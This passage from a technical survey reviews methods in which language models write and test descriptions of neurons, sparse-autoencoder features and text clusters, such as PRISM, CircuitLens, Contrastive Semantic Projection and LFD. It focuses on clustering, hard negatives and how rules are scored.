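PRISM scored 0.85 with five clusters, while the single descriptions that OpenAI had published for the same neurons scored 0.64. Part of this lead must come from something other than clustering, such as the choice of excerpts or the explainer, because PRISM scored 0.75 with only one cluster. Picking the best of five descriptions also raises the score by itself. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the average score was 0.52, but the best of the five scored 0.65. This chance gain of 0.13 is larger than the 0.10 PRISM gained by going from one cluster to five.

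PRISM's descriptions average 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the shuffled descriptions, which is better evidence that PRISM's descriptions are related to their neurons. Neither score measures whether the five descriptions together cover the inputs that activate a neuron, although this coverage is the main reason for having five.

PRISM did less well on sparse-autoencoder features. Its best description tied with an earlier method on features from GPT-2 Small, at 0.57, and scored slightly lower on features from Google's Gemma, at 0.54 against 0.58. Kopf and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons can be interpreted more reliably than such features. But the averaging may be partly responsible. An excerpt where a feature fires strongly on one token in 512 has a low average, and may rank below excerpts where the feature fires weakly but often.

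The GPT-2 XL test was also repeated with excerpts from other ranges of activation. Excerpts from the top quarter gave the same best score as the top 1%, and the three lower quarters gave 0.69 to 0.74. The score is high when texts activate the neuron more than random texts do, so even an accurate description of inputs with low activations would be expected to score badly. The lower scores therefore don't prove that weaker activations have no describable meaning.

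Clustering by meaning can also split a group that one simple rule would cover. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, PRISM gave one description about a person's name containing "ib" (score 0.89) and another about International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis (0.99). "IBM" and "fibrosis" also contain those two letters, so the feature may track that spelling across unrelated topics. A sentence encoder that separates names from companies and diseases would hide the shared spelling.

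In PRISM, a neuron counts as more polysemantic when its five descriptions are less similar. Seven people who wrote their own descriptions for eight units broadly agreed with this measure. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, they rated the similarity of the descriptions at 0.40, and PRISM's score was 0.38. However, they were describing PRISM's clusters, so their agreement can't show whether PRISM grouped the inputs correctly.

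### CircuitLens: grouping by pathway

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, split a feature's inputs according to how the target model came to activate the feature. Their method, CircuitLens, uses features from a *transcoder*, a network that learns to reproduce the output of a feed-forward layer from its input through a small number of active features. With transcoders, it is fairly easy to calculate how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one. In the simplest form, the contribution on a token is

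$$c = a_{\text{earlier}}\,(d_{\text{earlier}} \cdot e_{\text{later}})$$

where $a_{\text{earlier}}$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_{\text{earlier}}$ is the direction it adds to the model's activations, and $e_{\text{later}}$ is the direction to which the later feature responds. The contribution is large when the earlier feature is active and the two directions line up.

CircuitLens selects 100 inputs from across the full range of a feature's activations, with extra weight on the rarer strong ones. For each input, it lists the main contributors, which are earlier features and *attention heads*, the parts of the model that bring in information from other tokens. It drops contributors that appear for only a few inputs and compares the remaining lists by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shared contributors divided by the number of distinct contributors across both lists. If one input's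 contributors are P, Q and R and another's are Q, R and S, the similarity is 2/4. Density-based clustering then groups inputs with similar lists, without a preset number of clusters.

The explainer describes each cluster from a shortened text that keeps only the tokens that mattered, then merges the descriptions into one. In one cluster for a feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, the activating tokens were words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the". These words don't suggest a rule, but the contributors included earlier features for arms and for joint diseases, and the feature helped the model produce names of body parts. Another cluster for the same feature depended on earlier features that respond to dashes.

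Features had an average of 1.05 clusters in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, and just under three in layers 12 and 21. The clustering sometimes divides a single meaning too finely. For one feature that responded to colours, the usual setting separated white clothing from green and black boxes and bags, and left white flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock outside every cluster. A looser setting put them all together, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider the clearer interpretation.

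CircuitLens was compared with a standard method that gives the explainer, the language model that writes a feature's description, 15 inputs that strongly activate the feature. *Clarity* measures whether a language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature. *Purity* measures whether the inputs that activate the feature fit the description. When both methods used the strongest activations from the same 2.3 billion tokens, CircuitLens had higher clarity in all ten layers tested, for example 0.80 against 0.49 in layer 0 and 0.54 against 0.39 in layer 21. Its purity was higher in five layers and lower in the other five.

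CircuitLens had lower purity than the standard method in every layer when it used inputs from the whole range of activations, but those inputs came from only 24 million tokens. The lower purity could therefore be due to the wider range or the smaller collection. CircuitLens also has no version without clustering, so the gain in clarity may come from the shortened texts rather than the clustering. The evidence for grouping by pathway consists mainly of individual examples.

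### Categories of reasoning steps

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the kinds of steps language models take when they reason. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoder had only 5 to 50 features instead of the usual thousands, so it worked as a clustering method, with each feature defining one category of sentences.

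For each category, the explainer read the 100 sentences that activated the feature most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same category, then wrote a title and a description. The random sentences show what an ordinary member of the category looks like, which protects against the problem with the meter readings.

A description works better as a rule if it also includes what doesn't belong in the category. For example, a category of checking steps might include recomputing a result but exclude trying a different method. Without that exclusion, a reader could reasonably count trying a different method as checking, since it is often a way to confirm an answer.

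Venhoff and colleagues scored each list of categories on three measures and averaged them:

- *Consistency* is the average F1 score when a language model uses the titles and descriptions to sort sentences from inside and outside each category.
- *Completeness* is how confidently a language model can place sentences in their assigned categories.
- *Independence* is the share of pairs of categories that a language model rates below 0.5 for similarity.

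Consistency comes closest to testing the descriptions as rules, and a clear exclusion should improve it. A drawback of averaging is that very distinct categories can make up for inaccurate descriptions.

They tried six layers and ten dictionary sizes for each of nine models. Scores rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20, and they chose 5 to 15 categories for each model. For one model with 15 categories, they retrained the autoencoder five times from different random starting points. On average, 93.3% of the features in one run had a close match in another, compared with about 30% reported for large sparse autoencoders. People who independently labelled the same model's categories agreed with the explainer on 14 of the 15.

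### Three tests of a cluster

Even stable clusters can be an artefact of the method, and an explainer can write a convincing rule for a meaningless group. For this reason, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested their clusters in three ways in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*. They gave 3,800 mathematics problems from five collections to eight language models. For each solution, they recorded how active each part of the model was and combined this with how sensitive the solution's probability was to that part. They clustered these records with k-means, separately for each model and collection, which gave 40 sets of clusters.

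The number of clusters, between 5 and 12, was whichever gave the highest *silhouette score*. For one input, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for a clustering is the average over all inputs. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a value near 0 means that inputs lie close to a boundary. When the six papers form two clusters, paper E scores 0.86 but paper D, which is out on its own, scores only 0.30.

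For each of 40 sets of solutions, Goudarzi and colleagues shuffled the solutions 200 times into random groups of the same sizes as the real clusters. The real clusters had a higher silhouette score every time. This is a weak test, because k-means puts nearby points together. For example, a hundred points spaced evenly along a line have no natural clusters, but cutting the line into five stretches would easily beat random groups. The average silhouette score was only 0.20. A harder test would compare the real clusters with those k-means finds in artificial data that has the same overall spread but no clusters.

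To test whether the solutions in a cluster shared a method, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster. A cluster passed if at least four of the five used the same specific approach and that approach was more than a restatement of the topic. Opus passed 82% of the real clusters and 6% of random sets of five solutions drawn from other clusters, while GPT-5.4 passed 77% and 11%. The random sets are needed because the judges have to name each cluster, and they may name a shared approach where there is none. The test provides little evidence about solutions near the edges of clusters, because those near the centre are the easiest to name.

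One cluster contained problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory that the model had solved by turning conditions into equations and eliminating variables. Clustering the written solutions by their words gave quite different groups, with more than 70% of the problems sharing a topic in 82% of the clusters, compared with 37% of the clusters from activations. Groups based on text, like those in PRISM, can therefore differ from the target model's own groups.

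The last test used 50 problems, each with two paraphrases and usually two or three prompts that asked for different methods. If the clusters reflect the method, changing the method should move a problem to another cluster, and paraphrasing it should not. The prompts for different methods fell into more than one cluster for 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of paraphrases stayed in the original problem's cluster, but in Mistral-7B only 48% did.

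One percentage is a share of problems and the other is a share of paraphrases. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28% of paraphrases moved. Each problem had two paraphrases, so at least one moved for between 28% and 56% of problems, compared with 64% for a change of method. The difference is smaller than it first appears, but it is in the same direction in all seven models. However, Goudarzi and colleagues formed new clusters for these prompts, so the test supports their way of clustering more than it supports any particular cluster from the 3,800 problems.

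## Which negative examples should the language model see?

Positive examples have to come from inside the group, but negatives can come from anywhere outside it, and some negatives are much more informative than others. Positives can show that a rule is too narrow, because the rule will be false of some of them, but they can't show that it is too broad. For instance, "is a piece of text" is true of every positive example in any group of texts.

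EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows a word such as "don't". The explanation "fires on the word *stop*" is too broad, but it fits every positive example. Only a negative example that contains "stop", such as "we waited at the bus stop", can refute it. The scoring method of Bills and colleagues, which correlates predicted activations with real ones, hardly penalises this mistake. Predicting a high activation for every "stop" still gives a good correlation, because most words in ordinary text aren't "stop" and the explanation correctly predicts that the feature won't fire on them.

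### Late deliveries and near misses

Suppose an online shop's network forms a group of complaints about late deliveries. The table shows how many out of ten messages each candidate rule accepts from the group and from each of three kinds of message outside it.

| Candidate rule | Late-delivery complaints | Weather reports | Complaints about faulty goods | Thank-you notes for prompt deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
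| Is a complaint | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Is about a delivery | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Complains about a delivery | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complains that a delivery is late | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the negatives are weather reports, all four rules score perfectly, which gives the explainer no reason to prefer the last one. If they are complaints about faulty goods, "is a complaint" accepts all of them, and its balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5. But "is about a delivery" still scores perfectly until the negatives include the thank-you notes. A bad rule can therefore go undetected when the negatives resemble the positives in only one way.

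The last two rules still tie. To separate them, the explainer needs a complaint about a delivery that came on time, such as one from a customer whose courier threw the parcel over a fence. Patrick Winston called this kind of example a *near miss* in his 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT. His program learned concepts such as an arch from scenes of toy blocks. Two upright blocks with a third across the top form an arch, but the same blocks with the uprights pushed together don't, so the program can infer that an arch needs a gap between the uprights. A pile of unrelated blocks would differ from the arch in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

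Researchers now more often use the term *hard negative* for any input outside the group that resembles the positives. A near miss is an especially useful hard negative because it differs from a positive in just one respect.

### Why random negatives miss faults

Random negatives, which GnnXemplar uses, do remove the most careless rules. They are much less likely to expose a rule that is wrong only about a small set of outsiders. If a rule wrongly accepts 2% of outside inputs, the probability that thirty random negatives all miss the fault is

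$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

so more often than not the explainer gets no evidence of it. A 95% chance of catching the fault requires 149 random negatives. As with the electricity company's rule, even a small fault matters when the group is rare, because outsiders far outnumber insiders.

The inputs a rule wrongly accepts are usually similar to the positives, so testing it on similar inputs from outside the group, called hard negatives, finds them sooner. If the rule accepts 40% of the hard negatives, a random sample of six has about a 95% chance of including at least one that it wrongly accepts. Estimating how often the rule fails on ordinary inputs still requires random negatives, because the 40% applies only to hard ones.

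### Finding similar images that don't activate a unit

FALCON, a system for explaining image networks (Kalibhat and colleagues, 2023), used hard negatives. According to *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026), it extracts one list of labels from images with high activations and another from similar images with low activations, then deletes from the first list every label that also appears in the second.

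Deleting labels that also appear in the negatives is brittle because each label is either kept or removed entirely, even if it is only partly relevant. Suppose a neuron responds to cats in cardboard boxes. The positives might produce the labels "cat", "box" and "cardboard", and the negatives might produce "cat", "sofa" and "box", because one of the cats is next to a plastic toy box. Deleting the shared labels leaves only "cardboard". FALCON found that only about 20% of neurons met its criteria for a concise explanation, so it moved on to groups of features. Searching through combinations of features introduced settings that were very sensitive to the choice of model and dataset.

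Bouanani and colleagues return to single units, both neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. They measure similarity with *CLIP*, a network that places images and texts in one embedding space so that a picture lies close to a suitable caption. For each strongly activating image $x^+$, they choose the negative

$$x^- = \underset{x\,:\,a(x)<\mu}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x)\rangle$$

where $\phi$ gives the CLIP embedding, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\mu$ is its average activation over the whole collection. The negative is thus the most similar image among those that activate the unit less than average. Nothing in the formula prevents several positives from sharing the same negative, so thirty positives may bring in far fewer than thirty different negatives.

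The explainer is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. With the contrastive prompt, it gets a grid of nine positives and a second grid of their nine negatives. It must name exactly three visual concepts, of at most four words each, that are present in every image in the first grid and absent from the second. With the positives-only prompt, it gets just the first grid and names three concepts that all the images share.

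### Do contrastive prompts give better labels?

Bouanani and colleagues compared contrastive prompts with positives-only prompts on 200 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's embeddings, using six explainers from the InternVL family. Each prompt produced 600 labels per explainer. On average, 529 of the labels from contrastive prompts were distinct, compared with 390 from positives-only prompts, so the explainers gave the same generic label to different features less often. The contrastive prompts also produced longer labels, averaging 13.1 characters instead of 10.7, although a longer label isn't necessarily more accurate.

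A more direct test of accuracy used a second image-text model, SigLIP, to rate how well each label matched a set of held-out images, and then measured how well these ratings correlated with the feature's activations. Contrastive prompts significantly improved the correlation for all but one of the explainers. InternVL3-38B gained the most, at over 18%. For one feature, the positive examples showed women in various settings and the negative ones showed mostly men. The positives-only labels described human activity in general, while the contrastive labels were about women.

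The experiment compares similar negatives with no negatives. It doesn't test nine random images in the second grid, so random negatives might have produced some of the same improvement. The late-delivery example gives a reason to expect similar negatives to help more than random ones, but the experiment doesn't measure the difference.

### Subtracting what both images share

The second half of the method chooses a label without asking a language model. *SemanticLens*, the earlier method that it extends, averages the CLIP embeddings of the positives and picks the label whose text embedding matches the average best. Contrastive Semantic Projection, or CSP, first subtracts from each positive whatever it has in common with its negative:

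$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

All the embeddings have length 1, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the negative's direction is subtracted, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

Suppose "cat" and "carton" are two directions at right angles. A picture of a cat in a carton has the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$, and a similar picture of a cat without a carton has $(1, 0)$. Their inner product is 0.8, so with $\gamma = 1$, CSP subtracts $(0.8, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 0.6)$. Before the subtraction, "cat" scored 0.8 and "carton" scored 0.6, so "cat" would have been the label. Afterwards, "cat" scores 0 and "carton" still scores 0.6. CSP does this for every pair, adds up the results with more weight on images that activate the unit strongly, and picks the label with the highest score.

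Bouanani and colleagues tested each label by generating images from it and measuring the unit's average activation on them, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. They did this for 200 units in each of two standard image classifiers and two sparse autoencoders, with thirty pairs of images per unit. They started with labels from a fixed vocabulary of object names, then added labels from one prompt or the other.

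| Units from | SemanticLens | CSP | CSP with labels from positives-only prompts | CSP with labels from contrastive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 35.3 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder (TopK) | 50.4 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder (standard) | 29.0 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

CSP improves on SemanticLens for all four sets of units. Part of the gain could come from weighting strongly activating images more heavily, which SemanticLens doesn't do. But the subtraction clearly helps too, because increasing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to its best value, with the weights unchanged, raised the score from 28.6 to 34.4 on ResNet-50 and from 52.6 to 58.4 on the TopK autoencoder.

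The last two columns matter more for rules that a language model writes. Adding negatives to the prompt gained about two points in two rows and almost nothing in the other two. Bouanani and colleagues also tested the labels with three other ways of choosing among them and with a weaker setting of CSP. Labels from contrastive prompts did better in 18 of the 20 combinations, but never by more than about 2.5 points. So the evidence is fairly consistent that hard negatives improve what the explainer writes, but the improvement is small by this measure.

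The measure also favours labels that describe a unit's strongest responses. When Bouanani and colleagues correlated SigLIP's ratings with activations across the whole range instead, CSP came second to Linear Explanations, which fits labels to all the activations.

They also tried a softer version of FALCON's subtraction, which subtracts each label's score on the negatives from its score on the positives. It reached 29.6 on ResNet-50 and 53.4 on the TopK autoencoder, better than SemanticLens but well below CSP. This suggests removing shared content before scoring works better than penalising labels afterwards, although the experiment didn't test FALCON itself.

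One TopK feature shows how the subtraction can help. Nearly all the images that activated it most contained a spider, and methods that used only positives labeled it "spider" or "garden spider". The negatives contained spiders and insects but no webs, and CSP produced the label "spider web". The fifth most activating image had a web without a spider, which supports CSP's label.

### Skin images, where the negatives were too similar

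For a medical test, Bouanani and colleagues used a CLIP model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. They studied 64 sparse-autoencoder features, using sixteen positive and sixteen negative examples for each, drawn from about 25,000 skin images. GPT-5.2 wrote the extra labels because the smaller explainers tended to produce generic, non-medical ones. They had no suitable image generator, so the only score is 100 times the correlation between the feature's activations and a skin-specific image-text model's ratings.

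| Method for choosing labels | Eight diagnoses only | With positives-only labels | With contrastive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

Bouanani and colleagues report that contrastive labels raised the score by 35% on average, compared with 13% for positives-only labels. These averages depend heavily on full-strength CSP, which had the largest percentage gain because it started from only 12.2. It is safer to compare the last two columns directly, where contrastive labels gained 3.5 to 5.6 points with four of the methods and nothing with CLIP-Dissect. This improvement is larger than the one on ordinary photographs, but it comes from only 64 features, and the standard errors are more than two points.

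For example, several methods had labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", after a technique for taking magnified pictures of hair and scalp. The feature's negative examples were taken with the same technique, so the technique couldn't be what activated the feature, and CSP labelled it "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. Another feature's label changed from "hair shafts present" to "dense scalp hairs".

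Full-strength CSP did poorly on the skin images because the positives and negatives were too alike. Their average similarity was 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical. When a pair is that similar, complete removal of the negative's direction leaves a vector of length

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$$

which may consist largely of accidental details. Halving the subtraction keeps more of the shared content, and it gave the best result in the table. On ordinary photographs the best settings were $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 1$. The right strength evidently depends on the data, and Bouanani and colleagues don't have a principled way to choose it in advance.

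### Hard negatives for features in language models

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, apply the same idea to text. They argue that automatic explanations of features tend to be too broad and ignore polysemanticity, so they look for negative sentences that closely resemble the positives and use them to refute explanations. They found that these negatives exposed biases in existing explanation methods.

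Ma and colleagues also divided the explanation into separate components instead of using one free-form sentence, which suits polysemantic units such as the neuron that fires on both power cuts and meter readings. Their explainer refines the explanation repeatedly, and the attempts form a tree, so it can continue from another branch after a bad revision. GnnXemplar keeps revising one function, so a bad revision becomes the starting point for the next. Ma and colleagues report that both the structured format and the tree improved the explanations.

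To discover that a rule is too narrow, the explainer needs inputs that belong to the group but don't fit the rule, which negative examples can't provide. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes such inputs. If a feature supposedly responds to reasoning, the model tries to write a text that activates the feature but contains no reasoning.

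*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows most clearly how much hard negatives change a score. One language model, the explainer, described each feature after reading only activating excerpts, some with the strongest activations and some from each quarter of the range. Another, the judge, used the description alone to predict whether the feature would fire on a given excerpt. The first test included up to fifty activating excerpts and fifty random inactive ones. A second test used harder negatives, inactive excerpts where a different feature with a similar direction fired.

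Qwen2.5-32B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight target models, and Mistral-Small-24B judged them. The average AUC was 0.79 against random negatives and 0.68 against the harder negatives. When the two models swapped roles, the averages were 0.76 and 0.68. Under both arrangements, every target model had a lower score against the harder negatives. Descriptions that separate a feature from ordinary text may be much worse at separating it from a related feature, which is often the distinction a reader wants to understand.

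The harder test also weakened one of Delisle and Tan's findings. In some language models, a few enormous activations dominate the variation between inputs, and sparse autoencoders use many features to reproduce them. Delisle and Tan removed this dominant direction before training the autoencoder. In the five most affected of the eight models, this improved the scores of descriptions of the 100 most important features. Against random negatives, the average gain was 0.20 for descriptions written by Qwen and 0.08 for those written by Mistral, but against the harder negatives it was only 0.14 and 0.02. Testing only against random text would therefore have overestimated the benefit, especially for Mistral's descriptions.

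Delisle and Tan choose hard negatives using the target model's own features, whereas Bouanani and colleagues use a separate encoder. Inputs that a separate encoder places close together may be far apart in the target model, as with PRISM's clusters, and would then be easy negatives. Close neighbours in the target model's own activations are more likely to show where that model's boundaries lie. But Delisle and Tan used such neighbours only for testing, and it would be useful to know whether descriptions improve when the explainer is given them too.

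### When a negative is too close

Negatives that are very similar to the positives can lead the explainer to the wrong difference. CSP mislabelled a feature that responded to elephants because its negatives were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting them removed what the animals had in common, so CSP chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it correctly chose "African elephant".

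Bouanani and colleagues describe a related problem. If a unit responds to a cat in a carton, and all the negatives are cats without cartons, the contrast suggests the label "carton", which is too broad because an empty carton doesn't activate the unit. A language model can make the same mistake when asked only for the difference between two sets. If every negative for the late-delivery group is a complaint about something else, the explainer may answer "mentions a late delivery", which also covers a courier's polite notice that a parcel will arrive on Friday. A better prompt would ask for a complete rule that is true of the positives and false of the negatives, and would include some negatives that aren't complaints.

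Rules can become too narrow if a negative only just misses the cutoff for the group. Suppose the message "my parcel is a day late, but there's no hurry" activates the shop's neuron slightly too weakly to count as a positive. An explainer that treats this message as clearly outside the group may write *the writer angrily complains that a delivery is late*. The rule then excludes calm complaints, even if many of them are in the group. Using only positives well above the cutoff and negatives well below it, and leaving the inputs in between out of the prompt, would avoid this.

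An explainer may also list trivial differences when it can't find the real one. Bouanani and colleagues' contrastive prompt requires exactly three concepts, so if the two grids differ in only one meaningful way, the explainer has to come up with two more. Allowing fewer answers, or none, would reduce the pressure to invent them.

### How many negatives?

Very few experiments address this directly. Bouanani and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 10 to 100 for full-strength CSP. On ResNet-50, the score was 32.2 with ten pairs, 34.4 with thirty and 32.9 with a hundred. On the TopK autoencoder, it stayed at about 57 up to fifty pairs and then fell to 55.7. In GnnXemplar, twenty positives and twenty negatives per round of feedback worked best. Both experiments changed the positives and negatives together, so neither isolates the effect of the negatives. CSP also combines its images by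 arithmetic, so its results may not carry over to a language model that has to read every example.

A simple calculation shows why a handful is risky. Suppose a property has nothing to do with the group and occurs in a share $p$ of all inputs. The probability that it happens to be true of all $m$ positives and false of all $n$ negatives is

$$p^m(1-p)^n$$

If half of all messages mention a day of the week, the chance that three positives all mention one and three negatives all don't is 1 in 64. An explainer that considers a few hundred equally common properties would probably find several that fit perfectly by accident. With nine of each, the number in CSP's grids, the chance is about 1 in 260,000. More examples protect well against accidental differences, but not against a misleading difference that all the negatives share, such as the missing carton. Preventing that requires more varied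 negatives. For the late-delivery group, a few complaints about other things, a few polite messages about deliveries and a few messages about on-time deliveries that went wrong would be more useful than thirty complaints about faulty kettles.

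## How does the language model find and choose a rule?

Well-chosen examples rule out many bad candidates, but the explainer's first answer may still not be its best. Researchers therefore often treat rule writing as a search. The explainer reads a few examples and proposes many rules, and a judge applies each rule to a larger sample so that the best one can be kept. For two sets of texts, $A$ and $B$, the best rule $r$ is the one with the largest difference

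$$V(r) = \Pr_{x \in A}[\,r \text{ is true of } x\,] - \Pr_{x \in B}[\,r \text{ is true of } x\,]$$

If "mentions a late delivery" is true of 70% of the texts in $A$ and 20% of those in $B$, its score $V$ is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. "Is a piece of text" scores 0 because it is true of every text in both sets. When $A$ contains the inputs inside a group and $B$ the inputs outside it, a rule's balanced accuracy is $(1+V)/2$, so the two measures rank rules in the same order. The late-delivery rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

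### Proposing from a few texts, scoring on many

Zhong and colleagues had to propose rules and score them in separate steps because GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time in 2022. Each prompt contained five texts from each of two sets and asked how the sets differed. Five texts can easily be unrepresentative, so the researchers trained a classifier to guess which set a text came from, and filled two thirds of the prompts with texts it classified confidently. The prompts produced 60 candidate rules.

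The judge then compared 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set. For each pair, it decided whether the text from $A$ fitted the candidate better than the text from $B$, and then decided again with the texts swapped. Subtracting the second answer from the first cancels any general tendency to answer yes. For a rule that is either true or false of each text, the average is again $(1+V)/2$. The system returned the five candidates with the highest scores.

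Researchers had commonly used SUBJ, a dataset of sentences about films, to test whether models can tell subjective from objective writing. The system instead described the "subjective" sentences as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" ones as plot summaries, which is how the dataset's creators had collected them.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added the user's goal to the prompt. If one set contains English texts about sport and the other contains French texts about art, the most obvious difference is the language, which is irrelevant to a user who asks about topics. The researchers rated 79% of the proposals as relevant when the prompt included the goal, compared with 52% when it didn't. They also wrote the objective as the difference $V$ and withheld half of each set from the explainer so they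 could use it to check the results.

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for several rules at once, such as one for each cluster in a collection of news articles. Wording can't be improved by small numerical steps, so their method first represents each rule as a direction in an embedding space and adjusts the direction until it fits the data. It then sorts some texts by how well they match the direction, and the explainer proposes rules for what the texts at one end have in common. The method keeps the five proposals that best match the direction. It then repeatedly finds the least useful rule in the whole set and searches for a replacement.

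### Pairs of texts with opposite outcomes

*Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) presents LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD), which chooses the explainer's examples more carefully. LFD is designed for texts with a yes-or-no label. It first shows the explainer random groups of texts from the two classes, which usually yields one to three rules for the most obvious differences. When this stops helping, LFD switches to pairs of similar texts with opposite labels.

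Suppose the electricity company has marked one customer's message urgent and another's routine. Both customers have had no power since six, but one has a father on oxygen and the other is away until Monday. The pair is much like one of Winston's near misses, because the rule "reports a power cut" fits both messages and so can't explain why only one is urgent. LFD selects pairs of medium similarity because near-duplicates tend to differ only in accidental details.

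The explainer proposes two kinds of rule. In the *lexical lane*, each rule comes with a regular expression, a search pattern that a computer can match exactly, such as one for a final game score. In the *semantic lane*, each rule is a step-by-step reading procedure, such as checking whether a text invokes a statute without telling a personal story. LFD measures similarity by shared words in the lexical lane and by embeddings in the semantic lane.

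Each proposal has to pass two filters. Two language models from different companies apply the rule separately, and LFD discards the rule unless their agreement, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, is at least 0.70. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if the two answered independently at their usual rates. Suppose each model applies a rule to 10 of 100 texts, but they have only 5 of those texts in common. They agree on 90 texts, yet $p_e$ is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44 and the rule fails.

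A rule that passes must then improve the predictions of a classifier that already uses the accepted rules. This filter removes rewordings of earlier rules, because they add no new information. It also makes the final list longer and the rules on it narrower. Across ten classification tasks, LFD kept a median of 21.5 rules, while an earlier system, the Text Bottleneck Model, kept 6.

LFD and the Text Bottleneck Model both had an average balanced accuracy of 0.71, and each did better on five tasks. A classifier that used the full embeddings without rules reached 0.78. LFD did particularly badly on sarcasm, scoring 0.58 to the Text Bottleneck Model's 0.71, probably because sarcasm depends more on context and tone than on anything a narrow rule can capture. LFD also scored lower on sports news, but there the Text Bottleneck Model relied on the rule "mention of athlete or sports team", which almost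 repeats the label.

LFD's rules are clearer than the earlier system's. When people applied the rules for two of the tasks, their average agreement (kappa) was 0.69 and 0.68 with LFD's rules, compared with 0.27 and 0.45 with the earlier system's. However, much of this advantage comes from the lexical rules, and two models that run the same regular expression always agree. For five semantic rules about science and technology news, kappa was 0.75 between the language models but 0.39 between people.

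This gap also weakens a guarantee that Wang and colleagues derive for the agreement filter. If two judges are each wrong at a rate $\eta$, independently, and the rule is true of half the texts, then $\kappa = (1-2\eta)^2$, so a kappa of 0.70 would mean that each is wrong about 8% of the time. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, which raises kappa instead of lowering it. LFD also costs $5 to $15 and takes 3 to 10 hours for every 1,000 texts, which limits it to cases where people need to check the rules.

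### When the two sets come from a network

LFD and the three methods by Zhong and colleagues explain data, not networks. The 2022 work came closest to explaining a network when it described clusters of Wikipedia sentences, grouped by their embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. On ten clusters, the system's descriptions scored 0.80 and a human expert's scored 0.77. However, the expert had picked the best of the system's five candidate descriptions for each cluster, so the 0.80 partly reflects the expert's judgment. The 2024 method also uses embeddings, but only to help find rules about the texts.

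Some related methods compare the responses of two language models, including those in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) and *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). These methods explain what the models produce, whereas GnnXemplar, PRISM and CircuitLens explain groups of inputs that a network represents alike.

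The search barely changes when $A$ and $B$ come from inside and outside an internal group, but a rule must separate them more accurately to be useful. In a comparison of two collections of text, even a small difference can be worth reporting. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts any property whose rates differ by more than one percentage point. The 2023 system found that women mentioned children or family more often than men did when describing happy moments, with $V = 0.08$. That difference may interest a social scientist, but as a rule for telling the two sets apart it has a balanced accuracy of 0.54, which would make a neuron's explanation almost worthless.

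Researchers can also get new examples to test a rule much more easily with a network than with a collection of old film reviews, because they can run any new text through the target model and measure its activations. PRISM uses newly written texts to score finished descriptions. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model also uses the measured activations during the search to decide what to do next with each explanation.

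This kind of test can show that a plausible explanation is wrong. One feature's published description was about web development instructions, but texts written to fit it didn't activate the feature at all. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer on activation scores from many features, instead of starting a new search for each one. Its explainer described the same feature as responding to the programming language Dart, and texts based on that description activated the feature strongly.

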